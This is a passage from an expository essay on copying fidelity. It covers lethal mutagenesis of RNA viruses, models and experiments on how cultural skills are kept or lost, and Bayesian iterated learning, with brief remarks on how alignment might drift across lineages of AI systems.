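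In direct contests, A won. The researchers then added 5-fluorouracil, a mutagen (a chemical that causes copying errors). The more they added, the better B did, and above about 30 micrograms per millilitre B won. A second mutagen also helped B. Simulations based on the fitness of the individual clones predicted a win for A, so individual fitness couldn't explain B's success. Contests between single clones showed the same trend on average, so a lucky mutation in one population probably didn't decide the outcome.

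A separate experiment measured the robustness directly. The researchers took 24 lineages from each population and passed each one from plaque to plaque for about 25 generations, so that selection had little effect. Both sets lost fitness, but A lost much more. The researchers estimated that an average harmful mutation reduced fitness by about 44% in A and about 6% in B. The two populations did not differ significantly in how often they acquired harmful mutations.

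So B was robust because its mutations were milder, and there is no sign that more of them were neutral. The formula above does not explain this, because severity makes no difference in it. Sanjuán and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the classical model's omission of multiple and back mutations. Another possible reason is that the formula describes a population at equilibrium, while a contest that starts from about 100 infectious particles on each side may not last long enough for mild mutations to accumulate.

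### When the whole population dies

Survival of the flattest, like Eigen's threshold, changes which variants make up a population but does not necessarily kill it. In lethal mutagenesis, by contrast, virologists try to cure an infection by raising the virus's mutation rate until the viral population dies out.

Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke (2007), in *Theory of Lethal Mutagenesis for Viruses*, gave this idea a theory of its own, since researchers had until then mostly cited Eigen. In their criterion, extinction follows if each genotype leaves, on average, fewer than one descendant that goes on to infect a new cell. Let R be the number of new infections that an unmutated virus would cause. Together with the formula for mean fitness, the criterion becomes

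R·exp(−U(1 − ν)) < 1, or U > ln R/(1 − ν).

A virus with R = 10 and no neutral mutations dies out above 2.3 mutations per copy, and one with R = 1,000 dies out above 6.9. If half of the mutations are neutral, both limits double. The error threshold for σ = 10 is also 2.3, but only because R and σ are both 10 in this example. A drug that blocked half of all new infections would halve R without changing σ.

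The two kinds of loss can work against each other. If the 10 and the 6 of the earlier example are values of R, the population on the steep peak dies out at U = 2.3, but the one on the flat peak lasts until about 3.6. At three mutations per copy, a virus population that has lost its fastest sequence to a more robust one therefore survives, when it would otherwise have died out. O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010), in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?*, examined how much protection evolution could provide in this way. In their models, including some based on RNA folding, a high mutation rate promoted robustness, but the gain was unlikely to greatly raise the mutation rate needed for certain extinction.

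### Ribavirin and poliovirus

The best-known experiment on the subject is older than this theory. Crotty, Cameron and Andino (2001), in *RNA virus error catastrophe*, treated poliovirus with ribavirin, a drug already used against hepatitis C. Ribavirin resembles the building block G and pairs with C, but part of the molecule can rotate so that it pairs with U instead. It can therefore turn a C into a U over successive copyings. Poliovirus grown in the drug accumulated mutations, and Crotty and colleagues attributed the antiviral effect to them. Earlier work had suggested that RNA viruses tolerate little increase in mutation. In poliovirus and vesicular stomatitis virus, only a 1.1- to 2.8-fold increase in mutation frequency had cut the amount of infectious virus more than a hundredfold.

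Crotty and colleagues presented the outcome as an error catastrophe, but a collapse in viability isn't evidence of an error catastrophe in Eigen's sense. To show one, they would have needed to find mutants displacing the master because those mutants tolerate errors better. Wilke calls the label a misnomer at best and warns that it could lead to poor treatment decisions. A doctor who thinks in terms of Eigen's threshold would consider only the mutation rate, but under the extinction criterion anything that lowers R also helps.

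Ribavirin may not work through mutation in every infection. The drug also blocks an enzyme that cells need to make G, and *Structure and functionality in flavivirus NS-proteins* reports that the resulting shortage accounts for most of its effect on flaviviruses, the group that includes yellow fever virus.

### A phage that got better

In 2010, Springman and colleagues at the University of Texas tested the theory on T7, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists had studied T7 closely for two decades, so the group could predict in some detail how far a mutagenic drug should reduce its fitness. Contrary to their prediction, the viruses replicated 90% faster than their ancestors after 200 generations in the drug, The New York Times (2010) reported.

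This doesn't contradict the mean-fitness formula, but the formula assumes that σ is fixed and calculates how far mutation pulls the average below it. Mutation also supplies improvements, and if the best available sequence comes to replicate faster quickly enough, average fitness can rise even as the burden of harmful mutations grows. Predicting extinction therefore requires assuming either that the population has little fitness left to gain or that it will die out before gaining it. Bull, Joyce and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical Complexities in the Genetic Foundations of Lethal Mutagenesis*, noted that several laboratories had driven viruses extinct with high doses of mutagens, but that only one empirical study had tested the genetic theory.

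T7 can also carry many mutations. In *Experimental evolution of UV resistance in a phage*, researchers repeatedly exposed the phage to ultraviolet light. After 11 cycles, the average genome, about 40,000 symbols long, carried about 49 uncommon mutations, and the population was still surviving after 30 cycles.

Viruses can also escape in more specific ways. Poliovirus exposed to ribavirin has evolved more accurate copying, which lowers U directly, and other viruses have evolved copying enzymes that take up less of the mutagen.

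### What mutagenic drugs have added

*Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity*, a 2022 review by Hadj Hassine, Ben M'hadheb and Menéndez-Arias, describes mixed results against HIV. In 1999 a group around Lawrence Loeb eliminated HIV in cell culture after 24 rounds of growth in a mutagen, but a later group could not do so with a hardier strain in 16 rounds. When that group added a small dose of a second drug, the virus did die out, but its mutation frequency had not changed, so the mutagen's role was unclear. In a 124-day trial in patients, a related compound, KP1461, changed the pattern of mutations in their HIV as intended, but its effect on the virus was inconsistent, and its developers stopped work on it.

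Various countries have approved other mutagens as drugs, including ribavirin, favipiravir and molnupiravir, which is used to treat Covid-19. Hadj Hassine and colleagues conclude that favipiravir and molnupiravir act through lethal mutagenesis, and they see it as an advantage that viruses do not easily become resistant to these drugs. Their main concern is patient safety, because the active form of molnupiravir can also cause mutations in the DNA of host cells.

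Viruses differ widely in how large a rise in mutation rate they can tolerate. Coronaviruses have some of the longest genomes of any RNA virus, at 26,000 to 32,000 symbols, and, unusually, an enzyme that corrects copying errors. When researchers disabled this enzyme in two coronaviruses, mutation rates rose 15- to 20-fold, but the viruses remained viable. A rise of less than threefold had been enough to severely weaken poliovirus.

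Some experiments fit neither the error threshold nor the extinction criterion. Díaz-Martínez, Brichette-Mieg and colleagues (2018), in *Lethal mutagenesis of an RNA plant virus via lethal defection*, infected tobacco plants with tobacco mosaic virus and gave them 5-fluorouracil. After ten days at the highest dose, the virus was significantly less infectious. Yet the treated plants contained as many viral genomes as untreated plants, about a billion per milligram of tissue. The genomes had no more mutations than usual, although the kinds of mutations differed. Three weeks after the researchers withdrew the drug, infectivity had recovered.

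They interpret this as lethal defection, in which a modest dose of mutagen produces defective genomes that can still replicate but cannot infect new cells, and these interfere with the intact ones, much as parasites do in a hypercycle. The plant experiment measured neither the interference nor an extinction, so it supports the idea only indirectly. If lethal defection is right, a virus's success depends on which other variants share its cell. In Eigen's equations, each sequence replicates at a fixed rate, and Wilke notes that their conclusions do not carry over when that rate depends on how common the other variants are. Defective copies could then drive a population extinct at a mutation rate that its intact members would have survived on their own.

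## Copying fidelity and the loss of skills in cultural transmission

Each RNA molecule in Eigen's model is copied from a single template, whereas someone learning to make a fishing net can watch several net-makers, ignore the clumsy ones, and go back for another look after a failed attempt. These options may help skills survive poor copying. Researchers who study culture have worked out how much they help, though some of them doubt that faithful copying is what keeps traditions stable.

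### One cultural parent or several

*One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) treats a cultural trait, such as knowing how to fish for termites, as something that nobody is born with and that an individual either has or lacks. In the simplest case, each member of a new generation picks one member of the old generation at random as a cultural parent and tries once to learn the trait. If the parent has it, the attempt succeeds with probability Q. When a share x of the old generation has the trait, a share Qx of the new one acquires it, so the trait declines like a lineage without selection or repair. With Q at 80%, about 11% of the original share is left after ten generations.

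Repeated attempts to learn from the same parent slow the decline but don't stop it. Three attempts raise the chance of success from 80% to 99.2%, but a learner whose parent lacks the trait can't acquire it however often he tries. After a hundred generations, the share of people with the trait is about 45% of what it was at the start.

Now suppose that each learner makes one attempt with each of n randomly chosen parents. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − Qx, and the learner misses the trait only if all n attempts fail. The share in the next generation is therefore

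x′ = 1 − (1 − Qx)ⁿ.

When few people have the trait, this is close to nQx, so the trait spreads if nQ > 1. Each person who has it serves as a parent to n learners on average and passes it on to nQ of them. The condition has the same form as Eigen's σQ > 1, with the number of parents in place of the master's advantage. If nQ is less than 1, the trait dies out even if everybody had it at the start. Otherwise it settles at these shares of the population:

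| Fidelity per attempt, Q | One parent | Two parents | Three parents | Ten parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 44% | 99% |
| 60% | 0 | 56% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 0 | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The formula treats a skill as a single unit. If a skill has 100 steps and a learner picks up each with 95% probability, the chance of learning the whole skill is about 0.6%, so the skill would need about 170 parents per learner to persist. But if learners can pick up a missing step from a second person, the condition applies to each step separately, and two parents are enough to preserve every step. Eigen's molecules are each copied from one template, so they cannot replace missing parts from another.

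Enquist and colleagues also consider whether a trait learned from a single parent could survive by being useful. If people with the trait live σ times as long as others, and so serve as parents for longer, the trait survives when σQ > 1, which is Eigen's condition. At 90% fidelity, the trait would have to lengthen their lives by more than 11% to survive at all, and by 111% for nine in ten people to have it. Enquist and colleagues consider effects of that size extremely unlikely.

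Rediscovery can also replace losses, much like the restoring step r in the first section. At 90% fidelity, keeping the trait in 90% of the population requires 47% of those who fail to learn it to work it out for themselves. But then nearly half the population would have the trait with no social learning at all. Rediscovery also doesn't favour any one version of a skill, so if there are six equally good ways to open a nut, people who reinvent the skill will end up using all six. In simulations with several parents, however, one version could become the custom by luck.

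How much this matters depends on the actual values of Q. Enquist and colleagues report that fidelity as high as 90% is rare in people and rarer still in other animals. Birdsong, one of the most accurate cases known, has an error rate of 15 to 25% per generation, even though young birds learn from several tutors. Skills that seem to be learned from one parent are often learned from other people too. Among the Maya, 64% of sons learned to hunt from their fathers, but 13% learned from other relatives and 23% from people outside the family.

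The paper's title is still a little too strong. Long apprenticeships may bring fidelity close to 100%, as the paper acknowledges, and at 99.9% a trait learned from one parent would take nearly 700 generations to lose half its share. Many crafts become obsolete sooner. The model also leaves out forgetting, which would make traits less likely to persist. In *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson point out that people can abandon a trait and later readopt it, so its success depends partly on how long people keep it.

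### How a small population could lose a difficult skill

Most skills come in degrees. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) gives each person a skill level z and assumes that all learners try to copy the most skilled person in the population. Learners usually do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better, through luck or a useful mistake. The typical shortfall is α, and the spread of the results is β.

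The average skill changes for two reasons. Learners gain by choosing the best person over an average one, and they lose by copying imperfectly:

change in mean skill = (best − mean) + average copying error.

Henrich assumes that skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose longer tail is on the high side. Its mean lies 0.577β above its most common value, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. If one draws N people from this distribution, the level of the best of them again follows a Gumbel curve, shifted upwards by β ln N. On average, then, the best person is β ln N above the mean. The copying error follows a Gumbel curve too, with −α as its most common value, so it averages −α + 0.577β. Adding the two gives

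change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill improves if N is greater than a critical population size

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy. If it is 5, only about one learner in 150 does better than the person he copies, and the critical population size is about 83. A population of 1,000 then gains about 2.5β of skill per generation, and a population of 50 loses about 0.5β. Each increase of 1 in the ratio makes the critical size about 2.7 times as large, so a skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 616 learners, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550.

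In this model, nobody makes an exact copy. A wider spread of errors helps because it produces more lucky learners for the next generation to copy. This works only because everyone can recognise the most skilled person. If learners chose at random, the β ln N term would vanish, and the average would fall in a population of any size whenever α exceeds 0.577β.

### The Tasmanian case

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Some of the difference seems to have come from losses on the island. Among the tools archaeologists found at Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone to bone rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record soon after. Henrich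 also lists cold-weather clothing, barbed spears, nets and several other things that the Tasmanians had either lost or never developed, while their stone tools stayed in use and improved slightly.

He explains this mixed pattern by the fall in N. He starts from an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact and leaves out children, the oldest adults and, because men and women had different tasks, one sex. That gives about 800 learners for a given skill. By the formula, 800 learners can sustain skills with an α/β of up to about 7.3, while 4,000 could sustain skills up to about 8.9. Isolation would therefore have damaged only the skills between these limits and left easier ones able to improve. The limit depends on the logarithm of population size, just as Eigen's length limit depends on the logarithm of the master's advantage, so even a fivefold fall in population doesn't lower it very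 far.

Henrich also argues against the suggestion by some archaeologists that the Tasmanians gave up fishing or warm clothing because these weren't worth the effort in their climate. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder and similarly maritime place, and they had fishing nets, sewn capes, bone tools and proper canoes. He doubts that chance alone was responsible, because chance would not mainly affect difficult skills, and somebody should have reinvented the lost ones over thousands of years, whereas in his model a reinvented skill decays again.

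Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. Their main theoretical objection is to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn largely from their parents, and later from a varying mixture of relatives, peers and experts. In simulations, population size had no effect on skill when learners copied their parents or the most common behaviour. When learners copied people at random, population size affected skill only within a certain range.

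Henrich defended his rule as a generous assumption. If skills decay even when everyone copies the best person, they should decay all the more when people choose less well. That is true, but his explanation still depends on the rule. If learners copied only their parents, equally badly everywhere, skills would have decayed on the mainland too, and Tasmania's isolation would not explain why they were lost there.

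He also extended the model to a mixture in which some learners copy their parents, and found the same critical population size. But the extended equation requires children to copy their parents with no loss on average. If they lose as much as other learners, copying parents adds to the loss without adding to the gain from selection. With that loss, if half of all learning is from parents and the spread of skill in the population stays the same, the critical size for α/β = 5 rises from 83 to about 6,900. A wider spread would lower it, but the threshold still depends on how people choose whom to copy.

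The archaeological objection is more damaging to the Tasmanian example. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only type of artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on to weave baskets, build bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and mine and trade ochre, all of which were harder. The model predicts the opposite, that a population loses its harder skills and keeps the easier ones.

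Fishing is also a disputed example. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has argued that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replied that the Tasmanians would then never have developed fishing, which he found just as puzzling as losing it. The contrast with Tierra del Fuego would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence for his model, because a skill that nobody on the island ever had can't show that a shrinking population loses skills.

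Vaesen and colleagues also question whether declining skill leads to simpler tools. People who have lost their best net-makers might practise longer, trade for nets, or accept a smaller catch because they have fewer people to feed, and Henrich's formula includes none of these responses.

### Population size in other societies and in the laboratory

If the population account is right, larger societies should generally have more complex technology. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested this prediction alongside at least one rival explanation. Two supported it, one of ten fisher-farmer groups in Oceania and one of 45 small-scale food-producing groups from several continents. The other six did not, and in four of those, complexity was related only to environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food.

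The relationship between population size and toolkits may depend on how people live. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) examined 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, even after allowing for the risk of resources failing. But larger societies also tend to have more specialists. A full-time smith can learn harder techniques than someone who makes tools between other jobs, even with only a few other smiths to copy. Vaesen and colleagues therefore argue that a correlation with population size isn't evidence for Henrich's mechanism unless the analysis accounts for specialisation.

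Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* describes an experiment in which Derex and colleagues varied group size directly. They showed 366 male students how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net in a computer game, then gave them 15 trials in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. The computer scored each drawing by how much food the tool would yield in the game. After every trial, the students saw the scores of the others in their group and had 40 seconds to study how someone else had built a tool.

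Muthukrishna and colleagues instead let each learner observe either one person or five. Observing five helped people build up skill in image editing and maintain skill in tying knots. A notice in Nature covered both studies, with the conclusion that larger groups are better at maintaining and improving cultural knowledge.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data from the drawing game and concluded the opposite, that the larger groups had done worse. In any such experiment, a group of sixteen is more likely than a group of two to include someone with a very high score, even if no one has learned anything. Comparing the best players can therefore favour large groups when comparing typical players does not.

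*An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* supports the group-size hypothesis. Kempe and Mesoudi divided 80 people into ten chains in which later participants could inspect either one or three earlier attempts at a jigsaw puzzle, and the chains with three accumulated more progress. In other studies, however, larger populations did not preserve more complex folk tales, and people who could study more paper planes did not build planes that flew farther.

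*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, nevertheless concludes that improvements are more likely to accumulate in larger groups, in groups whose members are only partly connected, and when transmission is more accurate, as with teaching and language. The zoologist Peter Richerson cautioned in 2013 that laboratory tasks capture real transmission poorly and recommended long-term field studies as a check.

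Most of these experiments vary how many people or artefacts a learner can observe, so they bear on Enquist's n at least as much as on Henrich's N. A villager who lives among thousands of people but learns only from her mother has a large N and an n of one. There is reasonably good evidence that extra demonstrators help, at least for some tasks, but it is much less certain whether a larger population by itself preserves skills.

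### Fidelity compared with invention

A culture can also grow by inventing new things faster than it forgets old ones. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) compared these influences in a simulation. Each group began with two of ten possible basic traits and went through 5,000 events. In each event, the group invented another basic trait, combined two traits it already had, modified one, or lost one. Less useful traits were more likely to be lost. They gave each group a single score for how far its culture had built up, based on the number, complexity and usefulness of its traits.

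The rate of loss alone explained 75% of the variation in this score. The rate of combination explained 30% and the rate of modification 10%, while the rate of inventing basic traits had no significant effect. These percentages overlap because the four rates had to add up to one. Cultures built up only when losses made up no more than half of all events, and they became much richer as the share of losses fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

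Each event adds or removes one trait, so a group's stock of traits can grow on average only if fewer than half of the events are losses. The figure of one half is therefore not an estimate of how much loss a real culture can stand. When Lewis and Laland let the rates vary independently, loss still had the strongest influence, which is better evidence for their claim. Invention mattered little partly because the simulation allowed no one to invent anything complex from scratch. Doubling the number of basic traits to twenty gave similar results.

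The simulation also does not model acts of copying. It uses the loss rate as a proxy for fidelity because an earlier model had shown that traits last much longer when people copy them more accurately. Lewis and Laland acknowledged that nobody had yet measured typical fidelities for different kinds of social learning. The threshold differs in other models. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 85%, provided that individuals already learned from one another. Fidelity had to be almost perfect if they began by learning alone.

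High-fidelity copying also preserves variants that don't work. When losses were rare and modifications frequent, Lewis and Laland's simulated cultures retained many poor variants along with the good ones. A population therefore still needs some way to drop the poor ones.

### Whether traditions depend on faithful copying

All these models count departures from the original as losses or lucky accidents. Dan Sperber and others think this view is mistaken about why traditions last. In *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, Claidière and Sperber (2009) point out that a cultural behaviour must both spread through a group and stay much the same as it spreads. They reviewed experiments in which chimpanzees and other animals learned from one another in chains, and argued with the help of a formal model that imitation may explain the spread but is not accurate enough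 to explain the stability. *What explains the stability of animal culture?*, a short account of the same work, attributes the persistence of traditions to ecological and psychological factors. A behaviour may last because the surroundings reward it or because it comes easily to the species.

The length of a tool illustrates their point. Suppose each maker copies the last tool with a random error of 3%, too small to notice. After a hundred generations, separate lines of tools will typically differ from the original length by about 30%, and they will keep diverging. Now suppose that hand size and the weight of the material make one length the most comfortable, and that each maker unknowingly removes a tenth of the tool's deviation from that length. The spread then settles at about 7%, although the makers are no more accurate than before.

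However, this pull preserves only the comfortable length. If a group began with tools 50% longer than that, its tools would be only about 5% longer after 22 generations. Attraction can therefore explain why a tradition stays the same, but not why two neighbouring groups with the same bodies and materials keep different traditions. Those differences last only if learners retain something arbitrary from the people they copied.

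*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015) defends faithful copying on similar grounds for certain kinds of tradition. If the purpose of each step is obscure, as in many technologies, a learner who omits steps that seem pointless may ruin the result. People appear able to copy such things closely. They attend to the actions as well as the outcome when they learn to tie a Windsor knot, and teachers signal which steps matter. Preschool children imitated an adult more exactly when she described her actions as the conventional way of doing things than when she presented them as a way to achieve a goal. The paper concedes that the usefulness of faithful copying doesn't prove that people do it.

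*Replication and emergence in cultural transmission* tries to combine the two positions by dividing a tradition into parts. On this account, naive learners copy the actions themselves with high fidelity, largely regardless of what the actions are for, which gives the tradition continuity. Its other features can then change as people adapt it to their own purposes. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, doubt that exact copying is the best way to achieve fidelity. A learner who copies the teacher's movements exactly may fail when working with harder wood. Taking the general idea and adjusting by trial and error may produce the same result more reliably. Feedback from the task then plays part of the role that Claidière and Sperber assign to attractors.

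In a 2002 paper, Robert Boyd and Henrich argued that culture can accumulate even though individual acts of copying are often poor. Learners see only someone's behaviour and have to reconstruct the knowledge behind it, which they said makes exact replication unlikely. In Henrich's formula, selective learning sustains a skill that nobody ever copies exactly. Averaging over several people can also compensate for poor copying. If five demonstrators each deviate from the proper technique by a random 30%, a learner who averages their techniques will typically be off by only about 13%. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the demonstrators share, such as those an attractor produces.

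The two accounts can also support each other. A system may have several attractors, each with a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. Suppose there are two good ways to tie a knot, and anything in between slips. Learners who copy either knot roughly will correct their small mistakes when they pull on the rope, so they nearly always end with the knot they were shown. Transmission is therefore accurate even though individual copying is sloppy. Which knot prevails will depend on chance and on whom people prefer to copy, as in the models of selective learning.

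In *When the City Speaks*, a recent experiment on how people give directions, participants received directions from earlier participants and then described routes in two environments, the regularly laid out "Manhattan" and the more complex "Barcelona". The kinds of words in the directions they received predicted the words they used later, even after they had moved to the other environment. This suggests copying, because the effect should have disappeared after the move if the surroundings alone had determined the wording. The researchers also expected terms suited to each environment to become more common from one generation to the next, but found no systematic increase.

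## What chains of learners keep and what they lose

The tools in the previous section ended up near a comfortable length because the example included a pull toward it. For learners who draw conclusions by the rules of probability, we can calculate the pull and the state that a long chain of them will approach.

The calculation uses iterated learning, a model Simon Kirby introduced to study how languages change. The first learner sees some data, such as a set of sentences, and forms a hypothesis about the rule behind them. She uses that hypothesis to produce new data, from which the next learner infers a rule, and so on along the chain. Only the data pass from one learner to another. A child, for example, has to guess the grammar from her parents' sentences, and if several grammars fit, her choice depends on the biases she already has.

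### Convergence to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens if the learners are Bayesian. Such a learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h) before she sees any data. After seeing data d, she updates it by Bayes' rule:

p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d).

Here p(d|h) is the probability of the data if h is true, p(d) is their probability averaged over all hypotheses, and p(h|d) is the learner's posterior. The prior expresses the learner's inductive bias as a probability. Griffiths and Kalish stress that this bias need not be inborn or specific to language, since it includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as limited memory and evidence from elsewhere.

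The learner still has to choose one hypothesis. Suppose she samples from her posterior, so that she adopts a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 70% seven times out of ten. People in experiments often choose in roughly this way. If all the learners share a prior, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches its prior probability, p(h), as the chain gets longer, whatever the first learner knew.

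The proof is short. Suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability of each hypothesis is exactly its prior. The next learner then sees data d with probability p(d), and adopts h with probability

Σ p(h|d) p(d) = Σ p(d|h) p(h) = p(h),

where both sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities p(d|h) add up to 1. So a chain that has reached the prior stays there. A standard theorem adds that a chain approaches the same final distribution from any starting point, provided that every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle. Intuitively, the first learner's data enter the chain once, while the prior enters at every step.

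More data per learner slows this down but doesn't change where it ends. A chain can get stuck, however, if two languages have nothing in common and speakers never make mistakes. No learner will ever confuse the two, so the chain keeps whichever language it began with. In Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, any overlap or noise is enough for the first language to eventually lose its influence.

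If each AI system in a lineage learned in this way, and only from its predecessor's output, the first system's alignment would have no lasting effect. The alignment of later systems would eventually depend on whether training tends towards aligned systems when the data leave the question open. If it does, the influence of a misaligned start would also fade.

If every learner in the chain also studies the same original text, the chain converges to the conclusions a learner would draw from her prior and that text, rather than to the prior alone. This is because Bayes' rule gives the same answer in whatever order she takes her evidence, so her conclusions from the text can be treated as her prior. For example, suppose the prior gives the correct rule a 40% chance against a single alternative, and the text is nine times as probable under the correct rule. In the long run, about 86% of learners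 will have the correct rule. The text has this lasting effect only because every generation studies it.

### A chain with two states

The numbers are easiest to follow in a chain with only two states, good and bad, like the lineage with a restoring step in the first section. Suppose a good system has a bad successor with probability a = 0.02, and a bad system has a good successor with probability b = 0.08. If g is the probability that the current system is good, the probability for the next one is

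g′ = (1 − a)g + b(1 − g).

With Q = 1 − a and r = b in the formula from that section, the good share settles at b/(a + b), or 80%. Each generation multiplies the distance from 80% by 1 − a − b, or 0.9.

| Generation | Good, after a good start | Good, after a bad start | Influence of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 92% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 87% | 52% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 70% | 12% |
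| 40 | 80% | 79% | 1.5% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. After 20 generations, knowing how the lineage began changes the odds only a little. Griffiths and Kalish derive the same expressions for a chain with two languages.

The long-run share depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, while the speed depends on their sum. If both are ten times smaller, at 0.002 and 0.008, the chain still ends at 80%, but 82% of the starting state's influence remains after 20 generations. Copying good and bad states more faithfully therefore slows the change without improving the final result. Reducing only the loss probability to 0.002, with recovery still at 0.08, raises the long-run share to about 98%.

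Some features of a language keep their original form longer than others. In *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor*, Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein asked how long a language as a whole takes to lose the influence of its original form. They modelled a language as n yes-or-no settings, or as n constraints ranked by priority, and found that the number of generations needed grows in proportion to n log n. Linguists could use this figure to judge whether two languages resemble each other because they share an ancestor or only because all learners share certain biases.

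A simple case gives a time of the same form. Suppose each generation picks one of the n settings at random, redraws it from the prior, and copies the rest correctly. The ancestor's influence lasts until every setting has been redrawn at least once, which takes 29 generations on average for 10 settings and 519 for 100. With 100 settings, about 37 are still original after 100 generations. A lineage could therefore lose some of what its first member passed on long before it loses all of it, and a test of only a few features could easily fail to distinguish partial loss from complete loss.

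### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

A learner who wants to match the previous speaker has the best chance if she always adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish found that this apparently small change can lead to a very different outcome.

In their example, each of two languages consists of a single word, which its speakers use for some objects and not for others. A learner sees one object and notes whether the speaker uses the word for it. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior gives the favoured language a probability of 60%. If the languages agree on the object, the learner learns nothing about which one the speaker uses. A sampler then adopts the favoured language 60% of the time, but a learner who picks the likeliest hypothesis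 always adopts it. With learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis, the other language is replaced in 52.5% of handovers from its speakers and the favoured one in only 2.5%, so the favoured language's long-run share is about 95%.

| Prior for the favoured language | Long-run share if learners sample | If they pick the likeliest and the languages agree on half of objects | If they pick the likeliest and the languages agree on a tenth |
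|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 95% | 76% |
| 60% | 60% | 95% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 76% |

Across these rows, the strength of the prior makes no difference to learners who pick the likeliest language. Their results depend only on which language the prior favours and how often the data fail to tell the two apart. A slight preference can therefore lead almost all learners to use the favoured language, though a strong preference can also end up weaker than it started, as in the last column.

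Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) emphasise the exaggeration in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*. An earlier conference paper with the same title (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths) gives figures for it. The languages in the conference paper assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, a little like verbs that form their past tense in different ways. Of the 256 possible languages, the four that put every meaning in the same class are completely regular. The prior makes each of these only 1.7 times as probable as a language with a different class for each meaning, and the four together have a prior probability of about 2.3%.

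When learners always pick the most likely language, completely regular languages make up 58% of the total after many generations if each learner sees ten examples, 70% with six, and 84% with three. With fewer examples, the prior has more influence on which language a learner picks. Irregular forms also become harder to pass on, because a learner can infer a regular rule from a single example but has to see an irregular form to learn it. In another simulation, the most common meanings were the most likely to stay irregular. This may be why the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses.

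One therefore can't infer the strength of a bias from the outcome it produces. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, can also be interpreted as a way of choosing the most likely hypothesis. If that holds for large AI models, a weak bias in training could come to dominate a lineage. But this is an interpretation of gradient descent, and the calculations above cover only a handful of possible languages.

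### Chains of people

In 2007, psychologists tested the prediction on 288 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student learned how the height of a vertical bar depended on the width of a horizontal bar by setting the height and being corrected on 50 examples. The student then gave 50 answers without corrections, and the next student in the chain trained on those answers. The students did not know they were part of a chain.

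The researchers ran 32 chains of nine people, eight for each of four starting relationships between width and height: a rising straight line, a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve, and no relationship. Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on the rising line. These were the eight that had started with it and 20 of the other 24. Three chains ended with the falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth person.

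Earlier experiments had found that people tend to guess a rising line first and learn it fastest, so the final state matched a bias that psychologists had measured separately. The few falling lines are what we would expect if people give that rule a small prior probability. However, the experiment doesn't show whether people sample a rule or pick the most likely one, because both would favour the rising line. The researchers also thought they would need much more data to be sure that the chains had reached their final distribution.

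Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, used a task in which more information could be lost. They asked people to learn an "alien" language with a word for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle, in black, blue or red, moving in one of three ways. The first person in each chain trained on random words for 14 of the pictures and then had to name all 27. Each later person trained on some of the previous person's answers. Each chain had ten people, and all believed they were reproducing the language they had been shown.

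In the first four chains, the average copying error fell by 0.75 between the first and last generations, on a scale where 0 means identical words and 1 means completely different ones. Towards the end of some chains, people reproduced the whole language perfectly, including words for pictures they had not seen in training.

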